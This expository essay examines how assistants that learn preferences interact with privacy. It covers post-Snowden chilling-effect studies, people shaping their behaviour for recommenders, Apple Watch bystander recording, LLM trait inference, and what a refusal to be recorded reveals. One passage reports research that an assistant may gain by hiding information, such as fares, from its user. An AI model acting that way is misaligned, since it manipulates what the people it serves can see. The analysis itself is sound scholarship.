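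If Alice would hate being secretly recorded, a machine that served her would have to weigh that against the better recommendations it could make from the recordings. But secrecy would keep the machine from learning how much she hated it, because she can't object to a recording she doesn't know about. Secret watching therefore gives better evidence about most of her preferences but worse evidence about whether she wants to be watched. If she finds out, the advantage ends, and she may become cautious even around machines that never deceived her.

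### Trust in what the observer will do

An assistance game leads to the opposite prediction, because the person gains when the machine understands her. Suppose Alice's choice of blog also determines ten later recommendations, each worth as much to her as the blog itself. Choosing a then gives her 5 + 100 = 105, and choosing b gives her 7 + 80 = 87. She therefore follows a openly, even though revealing her preference harms her as much as before.

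The person being watched is equally rational in both models, and the observer learns the same fact, but she expects the observer to use it differently. In the model of privacy-aware choice, the observer does nothing for her, so revealing a preference can only hurt her, whereas in a pure assistance game it can only help. The assistance game assumes that she can trust the observer, and with a commercial assistant that trust has to extend to the company that made it and anyone who might later get the records.

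*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* separates two reasons why privacy-aware people may dislike being observed. Some find it creepy that a smart thermostat tracks what they do at home, even if they have nothing to hide. Others fear the consequences, like risky drivers who refuse a device that reports their driving to an insurer.

Trust can remove the fear but not the creepiness, though in the additive model only the fear distorts choices. If being recorded lowers Alice's utility by 3 whichever blog she follows, she still picks her favorite. Someone with this kind of dislike may refuse an assistant altogether, but if she accepts it, her choices remain good evidence of what she wants.

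Even an assistant that wants only what its user wants may have a reason to limit what she sees, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, a paper that Russell co-wrote. One reason arises when she chooses only for the immediate result, because hiding some information can make her choice reveal more about what she wants. For instance, an assistant that wanted to know how much Harriet values legroom could hide the fares. Emmons and colleagues also prove that this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants, which is a strong argument for letting her do so.

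### Searching and reading after June 2013

Changes in behavior are hard to measure because the evidence is what people did not do. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a program for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had already begun, so researchers could study what happened when people learned of it.

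Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, a public index of how often people search for a term, to follow 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some came from a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media, and others were embarrassing terms that volunteers had suggested. Google's 50 most popular searches served as a comparison. Because the government's list included harmless words such as "agriculture," Marthews and Tucker had almost 6,000 people each rate how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble.

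After the disclosures, the index fell by about 10 percent for terms that raters thought might get someone in trouble with the US government. The fall in the United States was mainly in these terms, while in the other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. An earlier version of the study, which Tucker summarized in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, put the American fall at about 5 percent.

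StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's blog post, described these results as a small but definite change in the United States and no change in other countries. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration." Total searches kept growing, while searches for words that might interest the government decreased slightly.

One difficulty with Marthews and Tucker's study is that a term's score in Google's index can fall even when people search for it as often as before. Google divides the number of searches for a term by the total number of searches, and publishes a score from 0 to 100 without the counts. If a term keeps 1,000 searches while the total grows from 1 million to 1.1 million, its share falls by 9 percent. The study's comparison terms guard against this only if interest in them would otherwise have changed in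 the same way. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, a systematic review by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, found substantial problems of validity and reliability in research of this kind. Moon and Barlev (2026) warn in *Google search data for psychological scientists* that some searches yield meaningless data.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, avoided that difficulty by using Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. He counted the monthly views that 48 articles on terrorism-related topics received from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell about 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. Using a regression that allowed for the existing trend, he estimated the immediate drop at more than 30 percent.

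The article on Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, distorted these figures. It normally got about 72,000 views a month, but got 929,000 and 1.2 million in two months when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 percent, and the long-term trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With it included, the trend did not change significantly, so Penney's evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out.

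The spikes fit the additive model, since an article's value to readers can suddenly rise enough to outweigh their reluctance to be seen reading it. Penney gives this explanation and also suggests that the wars may have brought in occasional readers who worried less about surveillance.

He then compared the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive with articles on other subjects.

| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
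|---|---|
| Terrorism-related, rated most sensitive | 25–26% |
| US domestic security agencies | 7–19%, depending on the method |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The falls for the security and infrastructure articles were not statistically significant. Penney subtracts the general fall of 15 percent and attributes the remaining 11 points for the terrorism articles to a chilling effect, meaning that fear of surveillance deterred lawful reading. But the infrastructure articles fell 13 points less than the site as a whole, with no surveillance to explain the difference, so a gap of 11 points is less remarkable than it looks. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some of the fall could be that interest fading.

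Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the topics he studied if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. Surveys of people with more reason to worry give stronger results. Marthews and Tucker cite one by the writers' organization PEN, in which 28 percent of the American members who replied said they had censored themselves, though worried writers may have been more likely to reply.

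These studies make it likely that some people avoided sensitive subjects after June 2013, but the effect was probably modest, and most searching and reading went on as before. However, a preference learner models individuals, and a 10 percent fall in searches could mean that everyone searched slightly less or that one person in ten stopped completely. In the second case, that person's record would be badly wrong on the subjects she most wanted to hide.

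### When the audience is a machine

Unlike people watched by the NSA, an assistant's users expect something in return. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested how people behave when they know an algorithm is learning their tastes and may use what it learns to please them. They built a music player and had 750 people use it for two sessions. They told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the researchers would use their behavior to learn about people's musical tastes. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned.

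Participants who read that the recommendation algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it mainly used listening time. Listening times also changed. People who expected recommendations behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that they were trying to influence their recommendations and not just to please the researchers. Differences in the songs were not the reason, because the researchers kept the recommendations independent of what participants did.

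This is some support for the assistance game, since people who press a button more often because the machine learns from it are trying to be understood. But nearly half the participants said they also behaved strategically on their own music and video services, sometimes to conceal their preferences. Some ignored things they liked so that the service wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some hid their tastes so that the algorithm would not "pigeonhole" them.

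A program that took these people's actions at face value would misread both groups. Someone who presses "like" to teach the program seems more enthusiastic than she is, and someone who skips a song she enjoys seems not to like it. The program could correct for this given each user's beliefs about it, but those beliefs differ from person to person and are often wrong.

People also change their behavior when a machine has power over them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied candidates for jobs and similar positions. Candidates who knew an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human assessor, because they believed AI particularly values analytical people. The researchers warn that this could change who gets selected.

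Goergen and colleagues' candidates wanted to reveal something flattering, not to reveal less, and the theorem's first assumption rules out that motive. An assistant provided by an employer would have the same problem as the assessment. If Harriet thinks her manager can read its notes, she may open a report at nine in the evening to be recorded working, and the program will infer that she likes to work late.

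### Whether people get used to it

Being watched may distort people's behavior only at first, if they soon stop minding it. Two of the five people who ran Gumbo had worried about privacy, but after five days they wanted to keep using it. There is some similar evidence from larger groups.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reports what Americans did online in the 30 weeks after Snowden's first disclosures, using data from Microsoft's search engine Bing, Wikipedia and Tor, a network that hides people's browsing. The share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, while the birth of a British prince in July 2013 raised searches for the royal baby by 1.5 points in one day. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75 percent but were back to normal by the fifth week. Tor gained at most 15,000 American users in the first six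 weeks. Meanwhile, news coverage of Snowden kept growing.

These results are more compatible with Penney's than they seem. Someone can stop reading about explosives without looking up "privacy" or installing Tor, and avoiding an article is much easier than learning to use a new tool.

In March 2012 Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services, a change people could expect to affect them directly. *Anonymity, Autonomy, and the Collection of Personal Data* compares sensitive searches with popular ordinary ones before and after the change, and finds a small fall in sensitive searches that soon disappeared. Its explanation is that searching Google is still more private than asking another person. If so, sensitive searches returned to normal because people had no better choice, not because they had stopped minding.

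Penney argues that the effect can last, because views of the articles he studied were still falling 14 months after the disclosures. But that finding depends on leaving out the article on Hamas, and the other two studies found no lasting change. The evidence therefore suggests that the effect fades, at least for the average person and when the observer is distant and never seems to act on what it learns. None of these studies followed individuals, so they can't show whether the people who changed their behavior changed it back.

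The effect of being watched can fade in two ways. Harriet may remember that her assistant is recording and behave naturally because it has never harmed her. Her choices are then good evidence of what she wants, and nobody has hidden anything from her. She may instead forget about the recording. Her choices are still good evidence, but now because she doesn't have the recording in mind, as under secret watching, and the consent she gave on the first day does little to keep her aware of what she is revealing months later.

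A designer could distinguish users who trust an assistant from users who have forgotten it is recording by having the assistant remind some of them at random. Those who trust it would carry on as before, while those who had forgotten would change their behavior. The reminder would protect the second group but make their behavior less revealing of what they want, so a company that wanted accurate models of their preferences would have a reason not to send it.

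## Whether a refusal to be watched can hold

Someone who doesn't want an assistant to learn about her can disguise some of her choices, as Alice did with the political blogs, or refuse recording altogether. If Harriet leaves the feature switched off, the program gets no data from it, but other people's devices may still record her, and a program may use what she or others did share to work out what she withheld. Her refusal may even be a clue to what she wanted to hide.

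### People near someone else's watch

In November 2026 Apple began testing two features that let its newest watches collect the words of bystanders, meaning people whom a program records or draws conclusions about because someone else uses it (Snell, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer presses the watch's crown twice. The text disappears soon after the screen dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Siri Recap listens all day, or at times and places the wearer chooses, and writes short summaries of conversations.

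Neither feature stores sound. Apple says that for Siri Recap, the watch encrypts the speech it detects and sends it to the wearer's iPhone. A sealed part of the phone's chip transcribes it and condenses the text to less than half its length. Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a summary and keep nothing. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts this design with gadgets that record entire conversations. With Apple's design, a thief or a court could get the summaries from the wearer but could not get a recording from anyone.

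Bystanders get less protection. Live Rewind plays a chime whenever someone uses it, even on a silenced watch. Siri Recap notifies the wearer when a schedule starts or stops it but gives people nearby no cue (Rijo, *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, 2026). The age limit applies only to wearers, so an adult's watch can still summarize what a child says. Apple asks wearers to "be mindful" of the people around them, so bystanders have to rely on the wearer's courtesy.

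In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) tested the features for the technology site 404 Media by setting Siri Recap to listen constantly and wearing the watch over a holiday weekend. Siri Recap summarized his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. In a café, it summarized his chat with the barista, who did not know it was listening. While Cox sat typing, it summarized what the barista and other customers told each other about their holiday plans and a drunken night out. One summary named the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details.

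The features are off by default and Cox chose the widest setting, so most wearers would collect less. But the barista could not change any setting. Even if only one person in 20 wore a listening watch, someone in his position who talked within earshot of 20 people would have about a 64 percent chance of being near at least one.

Apple's description of whose conversations the watch should capture conflicts with Cox's experience. Apple says that Siri Recap favors conversations the wearer takes part in, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. It also says that the feature will summarize a lecture in a quiet room. A wearer is silent both during a lecture and while a barista talks to someone else, so the clarity of the speech can't distinguish the two.

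Apple chose not to have the watch learn its wearer's voice. This protects the wearer but leaves bystanders worse off, because a watch that could recognize that voice could ignore more of what everyone else says. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the watch worn by Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, summarized TikTok videos she was watching as if they were part of her own life.

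Apple also leaves speakers unidentified, so a summary may mention a promise to send a contract without saying who made it. Tangermann reports that this made the summaries much less useful, and MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly found, after two weeks of testing, that the privacy safeguards limit what the feature can do.

Because the summary doesn't identify speakers, a stranger who found it might not learn who had spoken, though Apple notes that it may include names people say aloud. This doesn't hide the speakers from the wearer, and Cox, for example, knew whose therapy session he was reading about.

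Words can also help identify people when names and voices are missing. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of samples from podcast transcripts covering more than 12,500 speakers and asked how likely it was that the same person had produced both. When the samples came from different episodes, the two strongest models had error rates of 25 to 29 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is too inaccurate to pick one person out of a crowd, since a program that wrongly matched a quarter of strangers would produce about 250 false matches among 1,000 people. A match could still add to other evidence, such as the name of a city.

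The strongest models did considerably worse with samples of only 50 words. Fifteen seconds of ordinary speech is about 40 words, and Siri Recap removes filler words and signs of tone, so Apple's features probably avoid most of this risk, unlike assistants that keep full transcripts.

Eavesdropping laws give bystanders some protection. California, for example, forbids using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. A therapy session is confidential, but talk across a café counter probably isn't, because the speakers can expect others to overhear. It is less clear how such a law applies to a watch that keeps a summary but no audio, and a bystander who doesn't know about the summary is unlikely to sue.

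### What ordinary writing gives away

Harriet could avoid every microphone and still reveal a good deal about herself in what she writes. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models guess personal traits from text. It used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight traits, including age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a commuter names no city but complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn," a maneuver drivers know mainly from Melbourne. Anonymizing the text did not reliably prevent such guesses.

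Khan, He and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *GraphProfiler* from three programs, all running on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The programs guessed eight traits from invented profiles and were right 87 to 89 percent of the time. The researchers then tested guesses of age and sex on the real Reddit histories of 208 people, after filtering out comments that stated the answer. The simplest program, which gave the model a person's whole history at once, was right 92.1 percent of the time. GraphProfiler, which first turns the comments into a network of linked facts, was right 84.6 percent of the time.

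The scoring was lenient, since it counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, and a random guess at someone's sex is right half the time. But companies now have far stronger models than GPT-4o, so the figures are more likely to understate than overstate what companies could do.

Deleting a sensitive fact seldom keeps it from being guessed, because other facts correlate with it. Suppose one person in 20 has some illness, and Harriet's messages contain six ordinary clues, such as a change of diet or a habit of leaving parties early. Each clue is three times as common among people with the illness as among people without it. The odds that Harriet has the illness start at 1 to 19, and if the clues are independent, each one multiplies those odds by 3.

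| Clues Harriet deletes | Clues left | Estimated chance that she is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 97% |
| 1 | 5 | 93% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 0 | 5% |

A program that had never seen the word "illness" would still be nearly sure of the illness, and deleting any one clue would barely help hide it. Real clues overlap, so six of them would be weaker evidence than the table suggests, but deleting one would also matter even less.

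Khan and colleagues are more hopeful about deletion, because GraphProfiler can show which comments a guess relied on. These typically made up only about 3 percent of a person's comments. A model given only those comments guessed correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when given the same number of random comments. Removing the relevant comments also reduced correct guesses substantially more than removing random ones. Someone might therefore protect herself by rewriting a few comments instead of her whole history.

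However, guesses based on the full history were correct much more often than guesses based on those few comments, which suggests that the rest contained useful evidence too. The method is also awkward, because Harriet would have to let a program make the guess to find out which comments to delete.

### What relatives and strangers disclose

Other people's information can be evidence about Harriet. In 2020, the information scholars Solon Barocas and Karen Levy described "privacy dependencies," in which what one person discloses affects the privacy of another. The clearest cases are genetic. Suppose one person in 400 carries a certain gene variant, and Harriet's sister announces online that she has inherited one copy from a parent. Harriet's own chance of carrying it rises from 0.25 percent to about 50 percent, although she has taken no test and said nothing.

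Relatives' DNA can also reveal a person's identity. In 2018 police in California found the man known as the Golden State Killer by comparing crime scene DNA with a public genealogy database that included his distant relatives. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that year that more than 60 percent of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. They calculated that a database covering 2 percent of a population could find such a relative for nearly everyone in that population.

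In 2019 James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated how well an ideal program could predict a Twitter user's next words. The posts of eight or nine of the user's contacts contained about 95 percent of the predictive information available from the user's own posts. This is a theoretical upper limit for predicting words, not a measure of how much a program could learn about someone's private life. But it suggests that someone who closes her account remains fairly predictable if her friends keep theirs.

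Data from strangers can expose Harriet. The estimate that she had a bladder complaint relied on other travelers' data, which showed that 95 percent of travelers with the complaint choose the aisle. If she withdrew her record from a database of 10,000 travelers, that figure would hardly change. Differential privacy wouldn't protect her from this kind of inference either, because it preserves such patterns.

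Harriet should not be able to forbid every disclosure that bears on her. Her sister may want to discuss her own genes with other patients, and strangers may have good reasons to contribute to medical research. A rule that protected Harriet without silencing them would have to restrict how an assistant, insurer or employer applies their information to Harriet.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose that Harriet refuses, her friends and relatives say nothing, and the program honors the refusal by collecting no data about her. It still has the information that she refused. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 users refuse recording, and that a trait, perhaps an illness or an unpopular political view, is much more common among them than among the other users.

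| Users | Number | Number with the trait | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse recording | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Agree to recording | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All users | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

The program should put the chance that Harriet has the trait at 8.5 percent before it asks. Once she refuses, Bayes' rule raises this to 40 percent, without any recording. Of the 100 people who refuse, 60 don't have the trait, and a program that acted on the estimate would treat them the same as the 40 who do.

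Since Russell counts inaction as behavior, a machine that followed his third principle would learn from a refusal too. Designers have to make an exception to honor the refusal. The machine may learn that Harriet doesn't want recording, because it needs that information to comply, but its estimate of everything else should stay the same, at 8.5 percent in this case.

Erasing the word "refused" from her file isn't enough, because her record will still be empty where other people's are full, and a program trained on both can learn that empty records go with the trait. Designers would have to keep that pattern out of the training data and check that the program's estimates for people who refuse are the same as for people in general. They would also have to accept worse guesses. If the trait is an illness, the assistant will overlook it in 40 people it might have helped, unless they mention it.

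Companies that deal with Harriet may not want to make such an exception. Suppose an insurer charges more to anyone who refuses recording, and 30 of the 60 people without the trait agree to be recorded to avoid the charge. Of the 70 who still refuse, 40 have the trait, or 57 percent. If another 20 people without the trait agree, the figure rises to 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Economists call this process unraveling. Each person without the trait who agrees makes refusal stronger evidence of having it, until those who still refuse lose most of what they gained by refusing.

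### Which inferences people accept

Many people would rather limit what an assistant concludes about them than refuse it altogether. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) examines which conclusions people accept. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories. A program adapted from Shaikh's general user model drew conclusions from the chats in six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals, and linked each one to the messages behind it. In each category, participants picked one conclusion, and the program added the one it considered most sensitive among the rest. The study collected 215 sets of ratings.

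The 18 participants were mostly curious. They rated 77 percent of the program's conclusions about them accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest for conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman didn't dispute the program's description of her as possibly isolated, but she hadn't expected her chats to lead to it.

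Participants gave low comfort ratings even to 15 accurate conclusions, including one that connected legal records with a participant's gender identity. They were also uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate ones. The program treated details from a pasted job description as facts about one participant and inferred a lasting habit from another's single request. Some of its conclusions came from messages that someone else had typed into a shared account.

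Participants also cared who would use the conclusions. The table gives their average comfort, from 1 to 5.

| Who would use the conclusion | All conclusions | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns were still moderately comfortable with the platform (3.56). Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform, whereas the other parties were not part of that arrangement. The conclusions about relationships, which made people most uneasy, are also partly about their friends and relatives, who gave no ratings.

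Participants wanted to correct mistaken conclusions, restrict who could use conclusions that were true but private, and let conclusions tied to a passing task expire. Monteiro and colleagues propose that people should be able to accept or reject a new conclusion before the assistant relies on it, and should approve each outside recipient and purpose. They think this could make an assistant more useful as well as more private, since many of the conclusions people disliked would also have led to bad advice.

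The study had a small sample of young Americans who used AI a great deal. It excluded anyone who refused to upload a chat history, so it can't show what such people would accept. It also tested conclusions drawn by the researchers' program, and ChatGPT may draw different ones. Its best-supported result is the large gap between ratings for the platform and for outsiders, which appeared when the same people rated the same conclusions.

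### Consent to conclusions nobody can foresee

Harriet can consent to a recording because she knows what a recording is. Consenting to what a program will infer from it is harder, because neither she nor the company can list the conclusions in advance. If she clicks "agree," she accepts a risk of unknown size. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from a text and to rewrite the text to prevent those inferences.

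Consent can still mean something if it covers how the program may use its conclusions, whatever they turn out to be. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't know what the surgeon will find, but she knows the purpose and who will operate, and expects the surgeon to ask before doing something different. Similarly, Harriet could let a program draw any conclusions that help with her travel, on condition that it tells nobody else and asks before using them for anything new. These conditions fit what mattered to Monteiro's participants, who judged conclusions by recipient, purpose and the reason they had shared the original message. But limits on use alone don't help someone who objects to the program knowing at all.

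### Comparing the remedies

Requiring people to opt in protects them from being recorded without their consent. It works best when a user is deciding about her own device, as people who wear Apple's devices do. It gives no say to a barista whom the device records, and a single "yes" can cover months of conclusions that the user didn't foresee when she agreed.

Letting users see and edit their profiles is the best remedy for mistakes, which caused more of the discomfort in Monteiro's study than accurate conclusions did. But checking 1,000 statements at five seconds each would take 83 minutes, and new statements would keep arriving. Some people will also read things they would rather not have seen. One of Monteiro's participants was distressed by an accurate statement about how she had persevered under strain.

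Bystanders can't easily have the same remedy. To show the barista everything Cox's watch had written about him, Apple would have to work out which speaker he was, and Apple leaves speakers unidentified partly to protect bystanders like him.

Records can be deleted more reliably than conclusions. If a wearer deletes a Siri Recap summary, it disappears from all of her synced devices, though a copy she exported to another app remains. If a program deletes a conclusion about Harriet but keeps her messages, it can draw the same conclusion again. Even if it deletes both, it can still use whatever it learns about her from her sister or from similar strangers.

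Turning recording off by default does more to protect people who refuse. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the 900 people who don't mind recording never turn it on. About 62 of the 550 people without recordings would then have the trait, so the absence of a recording would raise the estimate from 8.5 percent to only about 11 percent, instead of 40. People with something to hide would be mixed in with people who never opened the settings. This works only if the program doesn't record who pressed "no." The default also means that fewer watches listen to bystanders. The drawbacks are that some people who would have benefited from an assistant's help never discover it, and that companies that want more data have a reason to keep prompting people to change the setting.

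A place can set a default for everyone in it. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman describes signs at his gym that forbid live streaming and ask people who film their exercises to keep others out of view. Members can enforce that rule because they can see a raised phone, but they can't see whether Siri Recap is listening through someone's watch, so the same rule for it would depend on every wearer remembering to switch it off. Wearers can already set Siri Recap to turn on and off by location, and Apple could let a gym or a clinic turn it off for everyone inside.
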